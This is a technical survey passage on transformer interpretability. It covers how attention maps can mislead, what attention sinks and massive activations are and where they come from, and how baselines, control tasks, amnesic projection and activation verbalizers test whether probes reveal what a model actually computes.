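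If a gradient map marks the opening words of a prompt as important, their influence may come from their position rather than their meaning. Moving the same words to other positions, or comparing them with unrelated words in the same position, would separate the two explanations.

The trained models in Zuo and colleagues' experiments must use position, since they could not reverse a string without it. The similarity pattern was available to them from the start and weakened in their later layers. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the models use the pattern early and then discard it, but they did not intervene on the pattern. Disrupting the similarity between neighbouring vectors while preserving each token's identity would test whether the models depend on that similarity.

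## Attention weights, attention sinks and very large activations

An attention map shows how a head divides its attention among the positions in a text. In trained language models, the largest weight often goes to the first token, whatever that token is, so the map may not show which words the model used. Researchers disagree about whether this pattern is a by-product of the architecture or does something useful. The extreme activations that usually accompany it can also distort measurements unrelated to attention.

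### Large weights with small effects

A head's weights at each position must sum to one, so a large weight may only mean that no other token was relevant. The head's output also depends on the vectors it averages. At position $i$ the output is

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j,$$

where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the weight on position $j$ and $v_j$ is that position's value vector, already multiplied by the head's output matrix. A token with a large weight and a short value vector adds little. In the example below, the three weighted vectors add up to $(0.5, 0)$. The last column gives each token's share, which is the length of its weighted vector along the output's direction, divided by the length of the output.

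| Token | Attention weight | Value vector | Weighted vector | Share of the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | (0.125, 0) | (0.1, 0) | 20% |
| 2 | 0.1 | (2, 1) | (0.2, 0.1) | 40% |
| 3 | 0.1 | (2, −1) | (0.2, −0.1) | 40% |

The first token gets 80% of the attention but contributes half as much to the output as either of the other two. A token's contribution also depends on the direction of its value vector. If the first value vector were $(-0.125, 0)$, the output would shrink to $(0.3, 0)$ and the first token's share would be minus one third, because it would cancel part of what the others add.

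Earlier layers also mix information from other positions into a position's vector, as in an induction circuit, so a head that attends to one word may be reading information about another.

### The debate over attention as explanation

Researchers argued about attention maps before transformers became dominant. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace studied text classifiers that put an attention layer on top of a recurrent network. They found that the weights correlated only weakly with gradient-based measures of each word's importance, and that for many texts, very different weights left the prediction almost unchanged.

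In *Attention is not not Explanation*, published the same year, Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter objected that Jain and Wallace had picked new weights separately for each text, and that a trained model might never produce such weights. They trained whole models to match the original predictions with different attention, and on some datasets this was much harder. They also gave frozen weights to a simpler classifier that saw each word without its context. The original weights helped it more than the alternatives did, so they contained information about which words mattered. On some other datasets, a model with uniform attention did about as well as the original, so the learned weights could explain little of the original model's performance there.

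The two papers are compatible. Attention weights can be informative about relevance even if other weights fit the same prediction, in which case the weights are not identifiable. Neither paper dealt with the many heads and layers of a transformer, where value vectors vary much more.

### Weighting attention by the value vectors

In 2020, Goro Kobayashi and others proposed measuring the length of the weighted value vector $\alpha_{ij}v_j$ in transformers instead of the attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$ alone. BERT gives much of its attention to separator tokens, but their value vectors are short, so they contribute little by this measure.

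Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, take direction into account as well. Their measure is the share from the table above:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\langle o_i, \alpha_{ij} v_j\rangle}{\lVert o_i\rVert^2} = \alpha_{ij}\,\frac{\lVert v_j\rVert}{\lVert o_i\rVert}\,\cos(o_i, v_j).$$

The shares at each position sum to one, and a token has a negative share if its contribution points against the output. For a whole layer, $o_i$ is the combined output of all its heads.

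One experiment compared contribution weights with raw attention and two length-based measures by ranking tokens on each measure and removing tokens by setting their value vectors to zero. Across four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, removing the tokens with the highest contribution weights increased perplexity the most, and removing those with the lowest increased it the least. The main tests left sink tokens in place because deleting them disproportionately hurts the attention-based rankings. The comparison is therefore good evidence only about ordinary tokens.

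In LLaMA-3.1-8B, attention weights explained 45% of the variance in contribution for tokens after the first, but only 8% for the first token. Contribution is defined as the product of three factors, including the attention weight, so these figures show which factors vary most but cannot show whether the contribution affects the model's prediction. A token that adds little along the output as a whole might still contribute strongly in a direction that a later layer uses.

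### The softmax constraint

*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, defines a sink as a token that receives high attention but carries little information. In LLaMA and similar models, the first token can receive the most attention in 98% of heads. Sinks in BERT include its separator tokens, and sinks in image transformers are patches of plain background. A common explanation for sinks is that attention weights must sum to one.

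In *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, Ran-Milo (2026) proves that a softmax model needs a sink to solve one kind of task. The task is modeled on the behavior of real heads, such as one in Gemma 7B that becomes active at apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token. Each sequence starts with a marker with no content, and one later token is a trigger. At the trigger, the attention layer must output the average of all the tokens after the marker, including the trigger. Everywhere else it must output zero.

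Let $V$ be the matrix that turns a token into its value vector. At the first position, the marker can attend only to itself, so its value vector must be almost zero. Suppose an ordinary token $z$ comes next and gives itself an attention weight of $\alpha$. The output there is almost exactly $\alpha Vz$, which must also be close to zero, so either $\alpha$ or $Vz$ must be close to zero. But if the third token is the trigger, the layer has to output the average of $z$ and the trigger, which it can't do if $Vz$ is close to zero. So $\alpha$ must be close to zero, and the marker gets nearly all the attention. The argument extends to longer sequences because each added token can only lower the softmax weights of the others.

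A single softmax layer with a low enough error must therefore, with high probability, attend almost entirely to the marker at every position except the trigger. For models with several layers, the proof guarantees a sink at some position in at least one layer. ReLU attention, whose weights need not sum to one, can solve the task without attending to the marker. Small trained networks behaved as the proofs predict.

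Because the task is the same in both cases, the comparison shows that the softmax constraint is the reason for the sink. The task matters just as much, because the theorem applies to attention layers that must output content on some inputs and nothing on others. A softmax layer without that requirement may not need a sink.

### A difference between positions before training

A random network has no attention sink because its attention is nearly uniform, but its first position still stands out. Averaging makes the variance of the attention output at position $i$ proportional to $1/i$, so the outputs shrink at later positions while the first position keeps its full variance.

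In their study of untrained transformers, Li and colleagues suggest that this difference leads training to settle on the first token. To test this, they trained 12-layer LLaMA-style models with one of two corrections, multiplying the attention output at position $i$ by $\sqrt{i}$ or by $\sqrt{i/T}$, where $T$ is the maximum length of 2,048 tokens. They counted a head as a sink head if its average weight on the first token exceeded 0.25. The first correction reduced the share of sink heads, and the second brought it close to zero. Perplexity on WikiText-2 was 21.3 for the ordinary model, 22.0 with the first correction and 21.0 with the second. On a second dataset, the perplexities were 30.4, 28.7 and 30.5, in the same order.

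Li and colleagues conclude that the difference in variance causes sinks. But the two corrections differ only by the constant factor $\sqrt{T}$, about 45. Both equalise the variance across positions, yet only one nearly eliminated the sinks, so the overall size of the attention output must matter too. The corrections also stayed in place throughout training, so they changed what heads could do at early positions as well as where the heads started. Fading the correction out after the first part of training would better test the effect of the starting point.

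### What the model has to predict

The training objective can determine whether a sink forms, as Rizwan, Salam and Uddin found in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026). They trained eight-layer softmax models of about a million parameters to find the value paired with a given key in a 96-token sequence. The first token received an average of 31.6% of the attention when the loss covered every position, but only 4.9% when it covered just the answer. Retrieval accuracy was about the same (32.0% and 33.3%), so the sink did not help with retrieval.

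Rizwan and colleagues compare these figures with an even split of about 1%. The causal mask makes the proper baseline higher, since early positions can attend to only a few tokens. Uniform attention gives the first token a weight of $1/t$ at position $t$, and the average of $1/t$ over positions 2 to 96 is 4.4%. The models trained only on the answer therefore had almost no sink. The others gave the first token about seven times the baseline weight, rather than the thirty times the paper reports.

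The result comes from three seeds per condition, and when every position was scored, the seeds ranged from 8.9% to 45.5%. Accuracy was also not far above the 25% that a model would get by returning any value from the sequence. Rizwan and colleagues conclude that the objective, not the architecture, produces the sink. The experiment shows that this architecture produces no sink on its own, but both conditions used softmax, so it provides little evidence about whether softmax is necessary.

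In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in much larger models. They trained language models with 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, changing one design choice at a time. The table gives some of the results. The sink ratio is the share of heads that strongly favour the sink token, and the last column gives the size of the largest activation.

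| Model | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Loss only on positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| Input-dependent gate on each attention channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Fixed gate on each attention channel | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |
| Head dimension of 8 instead of 128 | 11.3 | 4.1% | 291 |
| Extra normalisation after each module | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
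| Bounded function in place of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

Leaving the first 1,023 positions out of the loss removed most of the sinks. Sun and colleagues infer that sinks mainly help with predictions from short contexts, by letting some heads attend mainly to nearby text.

The results with gates support the idea that heads need a way to produce almost no output on some inputs. Models formed few sinks when they had input-dependent gates, which can scale a head's output to nearly zero when it isn't useful, whereas fixed gates, which can't respond to the input, left the sinks almost unchanged. This agrees with Ran-Milo's proof, in which the layer needs a sink because it must be active on some inputs and inactive on others.

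### How a sink affects the output

If the sink's value vector is short, attending to it shortens the head's output. Cunningham and Cirone argue that sinks also cancel unwanted mixing. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the value vectors of ordinary tokens have an average cosine similarity of about 0.2 with each other and about −0.2 with the first token's value vector. Small weights on many ordinary tokens therefore add up to a contribution in their common direction, and the sink offsets part of it.

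They tested this by scaling the first token's value vector towards zero in layers 2 to 30. Perplexity rose steadily as the vector shrank. Heads with short outputs now pointed along the common direction, instead of away from it or at right angles to it.

The rise in perplexity shows that the trained model depends on this vector. It is weaker evidence that the model depends on cancellation, because the scaling also shrank the part of the vector orthogonal to the common direction. Removing each part separately would show which one matters.

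Cunningham and Cirone also found that a head's output is shortest when the sink gets somewhat less than all of the attention, and they attribute this to the opposing directions. However, simple geometry gives much the same result even if the directions don't oppose each other. If the sink's vector is a fifth as long as the average of the others and perpendicular to it, the output is shortest at a sink weight of 0.96. With a cosine of −0.2 between them, that weight drops only to 0.93.

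### Where massive activations come from

Massive activations are values in a few coordinates of the residual stream that are far larger than the rest. They usually appear on the same tokens as attention sinks, and Sun and colleagues traced the connection in Llama and Qwen models. An early MLP writes extreme values when its input $h$ aligns with a particular direction $s$. In Llama 2 7B, its output in the affected coordinates is approximately $\lambda (s \cdot h)^2$, where $\lambda$ is large. The values persist in the residual stream until a late layer cancels them by writing opposite values.

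Almost any token triggers this mechanism when it comes first. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same linear map to it in every text, and this map turns it towards $s$. In all seven models tested, more than 98% of the vocabulary produced a massive activation when placed first.

Normalisation then gives later layers nearly the same input vector for each of these tokens. Suppose a token has a value of 1,000 in one coordinate and the rest of its vector has length 10. After rescaling, the part that distinguishes it from other such tokens is 1% as long as the part they share. Each head in the following layers therefore computes almost the same key for the first token in every text, and training can adjust the head's queries to match that key.

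Attention sinks can form without massive activations. Extra normalisation cut the largest activation by a factor of seven but barely changed the sink ratio, and replacing normalisation with a bounded function increased the number of sinks. Scoring only late positions reduced the number of sinks but made activations ten times as large.

*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) tests whether massive activations arise because the residual stream has to hold both intermediate work and the final answer. Vemula split the residual stream into a working stream, which layers can write to and erase from, and an answer stream, which only accumulates. By the end of training, the model predicts from the answer stream alone. If the double role caused massive activations, the answer stream should have none.

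An outlying coordinate developed anyway in models with 160 million and 290 million parameters. In the larger model, it was 3.4 times as large on the first token as on the average token. A stronger penalty on writing to the answer stream raised this ratio to 4.7. Vemula takes the result as evidence that massive activations serve a function.

The experiment shows that separating the two roles isn't enough to remove the outlier. But the answer stream receives gated copies of the working stream through a map that starts as the identity, and the outlier was in the same coordinate in both streams, so it may have been copied across without being of any use there. A comparison model that normalised its queries and keys had a much weaker outlier than the standard model (6.8 times the median coordinate instead of 28.3) at about the same perplexity. The standard model's outlier was no larger on the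 first token than elsewhere, so it may not be the same phenomenon as in large language models.

### The compression valley

Massive activations can change a measurement even if the researcher has no interest in them. To measure how widely a text's activations spread over different directions, researchers put one token in each row of a matrix $X$ and calculate the entropy

$$H(X) = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j, \qquad p_j = \frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k^2},$$

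where the $\sigma_j$ are the singular values of $X$. The entropy is low when a few directions account for most of the total squared length. In many language models it falls sharply in the middle layers and recovers towards the end, a pattern known as the compression valley. One proposed explanation was an information bottleneck, in which the model discards irrelevant information halfway through.

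Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, trace the valley to the first token. Let $M$ be the squared length of its vector and $R$ the total squared length of all the others. The largest squared singular value is the greatest sum of squared projections onto any single direction. Along the first token's own direction, that token contributes $M$ and the others contribute some fraction $a$ of $R$, so

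$$p_1 \ge \frac{M + aR}{M + R}.$$

If 1,024 tokens have perpendicular vectors of length 1, the entropy is 10 bits, the maximum for that number of tokens. If the first vector becomes 100 times as long and the other 1,023 stay the same, the first direction accounts for 91% of the total squared length and the entropy falls to 1.4 bits.

Measurements on real models agree with the bound, which is nearly exact in the middle layers of Pythia 410M. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also removed what the first layer's MLP adds to the first token in LLaMA3 8B. Without that update, the token's vector stayed within twice the length of the others, the normalised entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of dropping to 0.02, and the sinks disappeared. In some other models, sinks persisted after the entropy had recovered.

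The disappearance of the sinks is compatible with Sun and colleagues' finding that models can form sinks without massive activations. LLaMA3 8B had learned to use massive activations for its sinks and could not adapt when those activations disappeared, whereas the models that Sun and colleagues trained had learned to form sinks without them.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues propose that transformers mix information in the early layers, compress it in the middle layers and refine it in the late ones. They suggest that compression explains why linear probes for classification do best on the middle layers. The bound doesn't support this explanation, because the entropy can collapse without the ordinary tokens losing any information. In Gemma 7B, the first token's vector is long from the start and the other tokens' vectors shrink, so the valley may have little to do with the first token itself.

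### Controls for extreme tokens and coordinates

The simplest control is to drop the first token and calculate the entropy of the rest. *Towards Understanding the Shape of Representations in Protein Language Models* (2025) made a similar correction by removing boundary tokens, which have unusually long vectors and had been included in an earlier version. Without them, the effective dimension was higher at every stage but still rose and then fell across the layers, so the boundary tokens had distorted the values without creating the pattern. The same check on language models would show how much of the compression valley comes from ordinary tokens.

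Dropping one token may not be enough, because full stops and line breaks can also develop massive activations. Identifying the tokens to drop by the length of their vectors is safer. Scaling every token's vector to the same length avoids having to choose which tokens to drop, and it limits the first of 1,024 tokens to 1/1,024 of the total. Gahtan and colleagues used the same scaling to check their measurements of effective depth.

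Rescaling token vectors has no effect on their cosine similarity, which ignores length. If two vectors share an outlying coordinate three times as large as the length of the rest of each vector, their cosine similarity is 0.9 even when their other coordinates are orthogonal. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) compared the directions that represent negation in four languages. A single coordinate substantially inflated the similarity between languages in Gemma-3 4B and 12B, so the paper set that coordinate to zero before making any comparison.

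Principal components are just as sensitive to very large activations. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that in models with very large activations in the middle layers, such as Qwen2.5-1.5B, one or two components explained 50–90% of the variance in those layers. In models whose activations grew gradually, it took hundreds of components to explain that much. The paper puts Llama-3-8B in this second group, with a maximum activation of only 30 to 40, but Sun and colleagues found massive activations in the same model on almost any first token. The results probably differ because the two studies sampled different tokens.

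These controls correct a measurement without changing the model. The remaining tokens have still attended to the sink, so their vectors reflect it. To find out what the sink does, a researcher has to intervene, either by scaling its value vector, as Cunningham and Cirone did, or by blocking the massive activation at its source.

### Whether a sink is an artefact or has a function

Random networks don't have attention sinks, so sinks are not artefacts if an artefact is a pattern that would appear without learning. In the Pythia models that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues followed through training, the sinks, the massive activations and the compression valley had all appeared by about step 1,000 of 143,000. A comparison with random weights would correctly classify all three as learned, but it would not show how much they depend on softmax and normalisation.

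Researchers who call sinks artefacts usually mean that a different design would avoid them without making the model perform worse. The evidence for this is good. The gated model in the table had a tenth of the baseline's sinks and predicted text equally well.

The gated models learned to use their gates during training, but models that learned to rely on sinks perform worse when the sinks are altered or removed. Perplexity rose when Cunningham and Cirone shrank the sink's value vector in LLaMA-3.1-8B. In 2023, Guangxuan Xiao and others, who named attention sinks, found that perplexity rose by orders of magnitude when the first few tokens dropped out of a model's memory, and that keeping four of them prevented this.

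An attention sink can therefore have a function in the trained model that is needed partly because of the architecture. Softmax gives a head no direct way to output nothing, so the model learns to do this indirectly through a sink.

This function has little to do with the content of the first token. Mingjie Sun and others showed in 2024 that setting a few massive activations to zero makes a model's performance collapse, while fixing them at their average values hardly changes it. The activations therefore have to be large but don't have to vary with the text. An explanation of a head that attends to the sink should likewise describe which inputs leave the head inactive, and it predicts that replacing the head's output with a constant on those inputs would make little difference.

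## Probes: information that can be decoded and information the model computed

When a probe predicts a property from a model's activations, the model may have computed that property, or the property may have been easy to read from the text and carried along in the residual stream. The probe's accuracy alone does not show which case holds, because researchers can decode a great deal from almost any network.

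### Why decoding is easy

A linear probe with enough dimensions can fit labels that mean nothing. In 1965 Thomas Cover counted the ways in which a flat boundary can divide $N$ points in $d$ dimensions into two classes. If no $d+1$ of the points lie in the same hyperplane, the number is

$$2\sum_{k=0}^{d}\binom{N-1}{k}.$$

For up to $d+1$ points this equals $2^N$, so a probe can fit every labelling. For $2(d+1)$ points it can fit exactly half of the labellings. The activations of Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 coordinates, so a linear probe can fit any two-class labelling of 4,097 examples. It can fit about 98% of the labellings of 8,000 examples, but only about 1% of the labellings of 8,400.

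High accuracy on the training examples is therefore weak evidence unless the examples greatly outnumber the coordinates, so researchers normally test probes on held-out examples. This rules out memorised labels, but a probe can still generalise by decoding the input text from the activations, which almost always contain it.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that decoder transformers almost surely give different prompts different activations at the last position. For two prompts $s$ and $s'$, they consider the squared distance between the final activations as a function of the weights $\theta$:

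$$f(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta)\rVert^2.$$

If the MLPs use a smooth function such as GELU, $f$ is real-analytic, so a power series describes it near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. A single setting of the weights that separates the two prompts rules out the first case. If the prompts differ in the last token, the network can pass that token's embedding through. If they first differ earlier, one attention head can copy the differing token to the last position. Random initial weights therefore have zero probability of mapping the two prompts to the same activation. A step of gradient descent cannot map a region with volume to a set with no volume, so the probability is still zero after training.

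The proof assumes exact arithmetic and ordinary gradient descent, whereas real models round their numbers and usually train with Adam. Nikolaou and colleagues also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no collisions. They wrote an algorithm that recovers a prompt from the activations at every position of one layer. It tries tokens at the first position until one reproduces the observed activation, then moves to the next position. According to *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), this problem has a single correct answer, and the difficulty is computing it efficiently.

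The theorem also covers random weights, so the activations of an untrained decoder determine every property that depends only on the text. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, had already noted that a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from a lossless encoding. A probe's accuracy therefore measures how easily that kind of probe can learn to extract a property from activations with a given amount of training data. To find out how much the model's computation contributes to that ease, researchers need a baseline without that computation.

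### Embedding and random-network baselines

One baseline is the same probe trained on the token embeddings, before any layer has run. Another is the same probe trained on the activations of a network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports three probing experiments, each with 100 randomised networks and tenfold cross-validation, which holds out each example once.

| Property | Trained model | Randomised weights | Trained model against guessing | Trained model against random networks |
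|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | All | Better at every layer | Not distinguishable at any layer |
| Part of speech | BERT | All | Better at every layer | Better only in the middle layers |
| Coordinates of places | Pythia-160M | Transformer blocks only | Better from the embeddings on | Better by the final layers |

The sentiment result looks surprising, because BERT learned from a large amount of text and the random networks learned nothing. But the probe read an average over all the tokens in a sentence, which retains information about the words even in a random BERT. If $e_v$ is the embedding of word $v$, $n_v$ is the number of times it occurs among $T$ tokens, and $w$ is the probe's weight vector, then at the embedding layer the probe calculates

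$$w \cdot \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_{x_t} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_v n_v\,(w\cdot e_v).$$

The probe gives each word a score, $w \cdot e_v$, and averages the scores over the sentence, so it is a word-counting classifier. Word counts alone predict the sentiment of many film reviews, so a trained model has less room to improve the predictions.

Other features of the experiment could have hidden an advantage for BERT. A trained model can represent the effect of "not" on "good", but averaging over a sentence dilutes this. The researchers used 1,000 sentences, so each probe had 900 training examples for BERT's 768 coordinates. By Cover's formula, a linear probe can fit essentially every labelling of that many examples, so it can easily overfit, and the resulting noise makes a real difference harder to detect. The later layers did show a clear upward trend relative to the random networks. The experiment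 therefore shows that this probe's success is poor evidence that BERT has information about sentiment beyond word counts, but it does not show that BERT lacks that information.

For parts of speech, probe accuracy peaked in the middle layers, as earlier studies had found. Probes on those layers were more accurate than probes on the random networks, but this margin was much smaller than the margin over always guessing the most common tag. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats the margin over the random networks as the quantity of interest, because a linear probe can already recover much of the information about parts of speech from the tokens.

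The third experiment tested whether a language model learns a map of the world. The researchers averaged Pythia-160M's activations over the tokens of each place name and fitted a linear regression to latitude and longitude. They measured the fit with $R^2$, the share of the variation in the coordinates that the regression explains. The regression on the embeddings alone reached an $R^2$ of about 0.45. With random transformer blocks, $R^2$ fell to about 0.38 by the last layer, while the trained blocks raised it slightly.

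By the final layers, the trained model scored about 25 standard deviations above the random networks. That figure depends on how little the random networks vary, so it does not mean that the layers add much spatial information. Part of the gap also arises because the random blocks degrade the information in the embeddings, so a network that passed its embeddings along unchanged would also outscore the random networks. The embedding baseline of 0.45 is therefore a better reference for what the layers add. Training also shaped the embeddings, which probably reflect regularities such as place names in one region sharing words or endings.

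### Board positions in game-playing models

Random networks do much worse when the property is hard to read from the tokens. A well-known example comes from a transformer that Kenneth Li and others trained in 2022 to predict legal moves in Othello. Its training data contained only lists of moves, such as "place a disc on d3", and no boards. The moves directly show which squares have discs, but working out the discs' current colours requires following the whole game, because each new disc can flip lines of the opponent's discs.

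Li and others trained small nonlinear probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. The error rate was 26.2% on a randomly initialised network and as low as 1.7% on the trained one. Even on the random network, the probes did far better than uniform guessing over three classes, partly because many squares are empty and the activations still contain the list of moves. The gap between the two networks is much larger than in the sentiment experiment, and the natural explanation is that the trained network tracks the flips.

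Linear probes at first seemed to fail on the same model, with error rates above 20%. In 2023 Neel Nanda found that they work well when the labels are "mine" and "yours" relative to the player about to move. Black and white take turns, so a fixed direction for "mine" means black on one move and white on the next. A linear probe may therefore perform poorly because the researcher chose the wrong labels.

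The Othello researchers also changed the activations so that the probe read a disc of the other colour on one square, and the model's predicted moves shifted towards moves legal on the altered board. The comparison with random weights supports the claim that the model computes the board, and this intervention supports the claim that its output depends on the board it computes.

### Control tasks and selectivity

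Comparing a probe's accuracy across networks does not show how much of that accuracy comes from what the probe itself has learned. Testing on new sentences does not show this either, because they reuse most of the words from the training sentences, and a probe that has memorized each word's usual tag will still score well.

Hewitt and Liang proposed measuring this ability directly with a control task. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it wherever the word appeared. "Dog" might be a preposition in every sentence. The tags follow no linguistic rule, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. Hewitt and Liang define

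$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

A different control would be to assign a new random tag to each occurrence of a word. No probe could predict those tags on new sentences better than chance, so this control could not reveal whether a probe had memorised words.

They tested probes on ELMo, a recurrent language model that predates BERT. The table gives results for a corpus with 45 tags.

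| ELMo layer | Probe | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| 1 | MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| 1 | MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| 2 | Linear | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The linear probe and the large MLP are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the MLP can learn arbitrary tags nearly as well, so its high accuracy is weak evidence about how ELMo represents grammar. Reducing the hidden layer to ten units made the MLP more selective and barely lowered its accuracy on the real tags. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was the most popular way to restrain probes, did not reliably improve selectivity.

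Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. Probes on the first layer are slightly more accurate at predicting parts of speech, but they are also more accurate on the control task. The first layer's advantage may therefore come from how easily a probe can identify individual words there, rather than from a better representation of parts of speech.

The same comparison shows a limitation of selectivity. Control accuracy fell from 71.2% to 65.2% with the same probe design, so it depends on the representation as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises this objection after its own probe, which prompts a language model for the answer, reached 74.48% on control tags. Selectivity would have ranked that probe worst of those compared, but the paper's other tests indicated that it learned the least itself. Any probe can memorise tags more easily when activations clearly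 identify each word, so low selectivity may reflect good information about words instead of an overly powerful probe.

High selectivity can also come from the word embeddings alone. If each word had a random vector with no information from context, the real and control tags would be about equally arbitrary to the probe, and selectivity should be near zero. With trained embeddings, where nouns tend to lie near other nouns, selectivity would be high before any layer had run. Selectivity can therefore show that a representation has useful structure, but researchers still need the embedding baseline to find out whether the layers computed it. Barez and colleagues interpret high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property, which is a weaker claim than that the model computes it.

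Researchers have adapted control tasks to other properties. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) probes for geography and randomly permutes the target values among the examples. For numerical targets, it reports the proportion by which the real task reduces the control error:

$$1 - \frac{\text{error on the real task}}{\text{error on the control task}}.$$

On held-out places, a probe trained on permuted coordinates can do little better than predict the average location. With squared error, this measure is therefore close to $R^2$, and the 0.45 from Pythia's embeddings would count as a success. A permutation control tests whether the activations are related to the coordinates at all, while an embedding baseline tests whether the layers contribute to that relationship.

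A control should preserve any shortcut the researcher suspects the probe is using. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will succeed when patched into a run that answers directly. Activations from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising the position. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only from position. Another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate but breaks any link between individual activations and their labels beyond position.

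The paper scores its probes by the probability that they rank a random successful activation above a random unsuccessful one. Under the second control, this score fell by an average of 0.263 with Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.284 with Llama 3.1 8B. All 50 probes did better on the real labels, so they must have used more than position.

### Removing the decoded information

Even a property that the layers compute may have no effect on the output. In 2021, Abhilasha Ravichander, Yonatan Belinkov and Eduard Hovy trained models on tasks for which certain grammatical properties were useless. Probes could still recover those properties, and much of the information came from the word embeddings.

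A more direct test is to remove what the probe found and see whether the model behaves differently. If a linear probe has the weight vector $w$, the projection

$$h' = h - \frac{w\cdot h}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

deletes the part of the activation that the probe reads. A newly trained probe may find the same property in another direction, so researchers repeat the step until no linear probe does better than guessing. Yanai Elazar and others applied this method, which they called amnesic probing, to BERT in 2021. They removed properties such as part of speech and measured how much worse the model became at predicting words. They found no correlation between how accurately a probe could decode a property and how much the model suffered without it.

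Almost any ablation does some damage, so Elazar and others compared the result with that of deleting the same number of random directions. Greater damage than this still does not prove that the model uses the property being tested, because the deleted directions may also contain other information, such as the identity of particular words. The model may also use the property even when the deletion does no damage, because a linear projection can leave the property in a nonlinear form.

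*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies activation oracles, which are language models fine-tuned to answer questions about another model's activations. After further fine-tuning on a concept, some oracles could no longer report that concept, though a linear probe could still decode it from inside them. Ablating their middle-to-late layers restored the correct answers, so the information was present but the later layers did not turn it into the right word.

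### Descriptions that may only recover the prompt

Activation oracles belong to a group of methods that replace the probe's label with ordinary language. Patchscopes, an earlier method, inserts an activation into another run of a language model and lets that model complete a sentence about it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) take a different approach in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They train one model to describe an activation $h$ in a text $z$, and another to reconstruct $h$ from $z$ alone, so as to minimise

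$$\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2,$$

where $\mathrm{AR}$ is the reconstructing model.

All of these methods can appear to succeed through text inversion, in which the describing model (the verbalizer) recovers the prompt from the activations and then answers as any reader of the prompt could. Because the map from prompts to activations is injective, the activations contain enough information to recover the prompt. In a natural language autoencoder, the reconstructing model begins as a copy of the target's early layers, so it could recompute the activation almost exactly from a word-for-word copy of the prompt. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, list such repetition among the degenerate solutions that the training objective permits. Good reconstruction therefore does not prove that the description reveals anything beyond the input.

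Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* They call information privileged if it can be accessed from a model's internal states but not from its inputs and outputs. They used questions from earlier evaluations, such as which currency a country uses. A fine-tuned verbalizer answered from the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, while a baseline received only the original text and the question. Both averaged 64% accuracy, compared with 38% for Patchscopes. With Ministral 8B, the baseline scored 68%, the fine-tuned verbalizer 61% and Patchscopes 27%.

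They then trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from activations. When an ordinary Llama answered from these imperfect reconstructions, it also averaged 64%. This does not prove that the verbalizer works by reconstructing the text, but the benchmark results do not rule it out.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned a target model on biographies of invented people with invented attributes, to give it knowledge that was absent from the prompt. The target learned these facts, but both verbalization methods scored zero on all six attributes. In another version, the researchers used real attributes but shuffled them among the people, which broke associations such as the one between a person's name and country. The verbalizer's answers matched the original associations better than they matched the facts the target had learned, which suggests that the verbalizer was answering from its own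 knowledge.

The verbalizers may have scored zero partly because they could not produce made-up words they had never seen. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained oracles on more varied data and found that they could recover biographical facts a model had learned during fine-tuning. These facts did not appear in the prompt, so text inversion alone could not have recovered them.

### Tests that hold the text constant

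A cleaner test keeps the text the same and changes the model's internal state. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, gave a model either a complete problem or one missing a necessary fact. They found 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that occurred in its responses to both versions. Given the activations for these phrases from each context, the oracle classified both versions the same way in 53 of the 54 cases, and it never correctly identified the missing fact.

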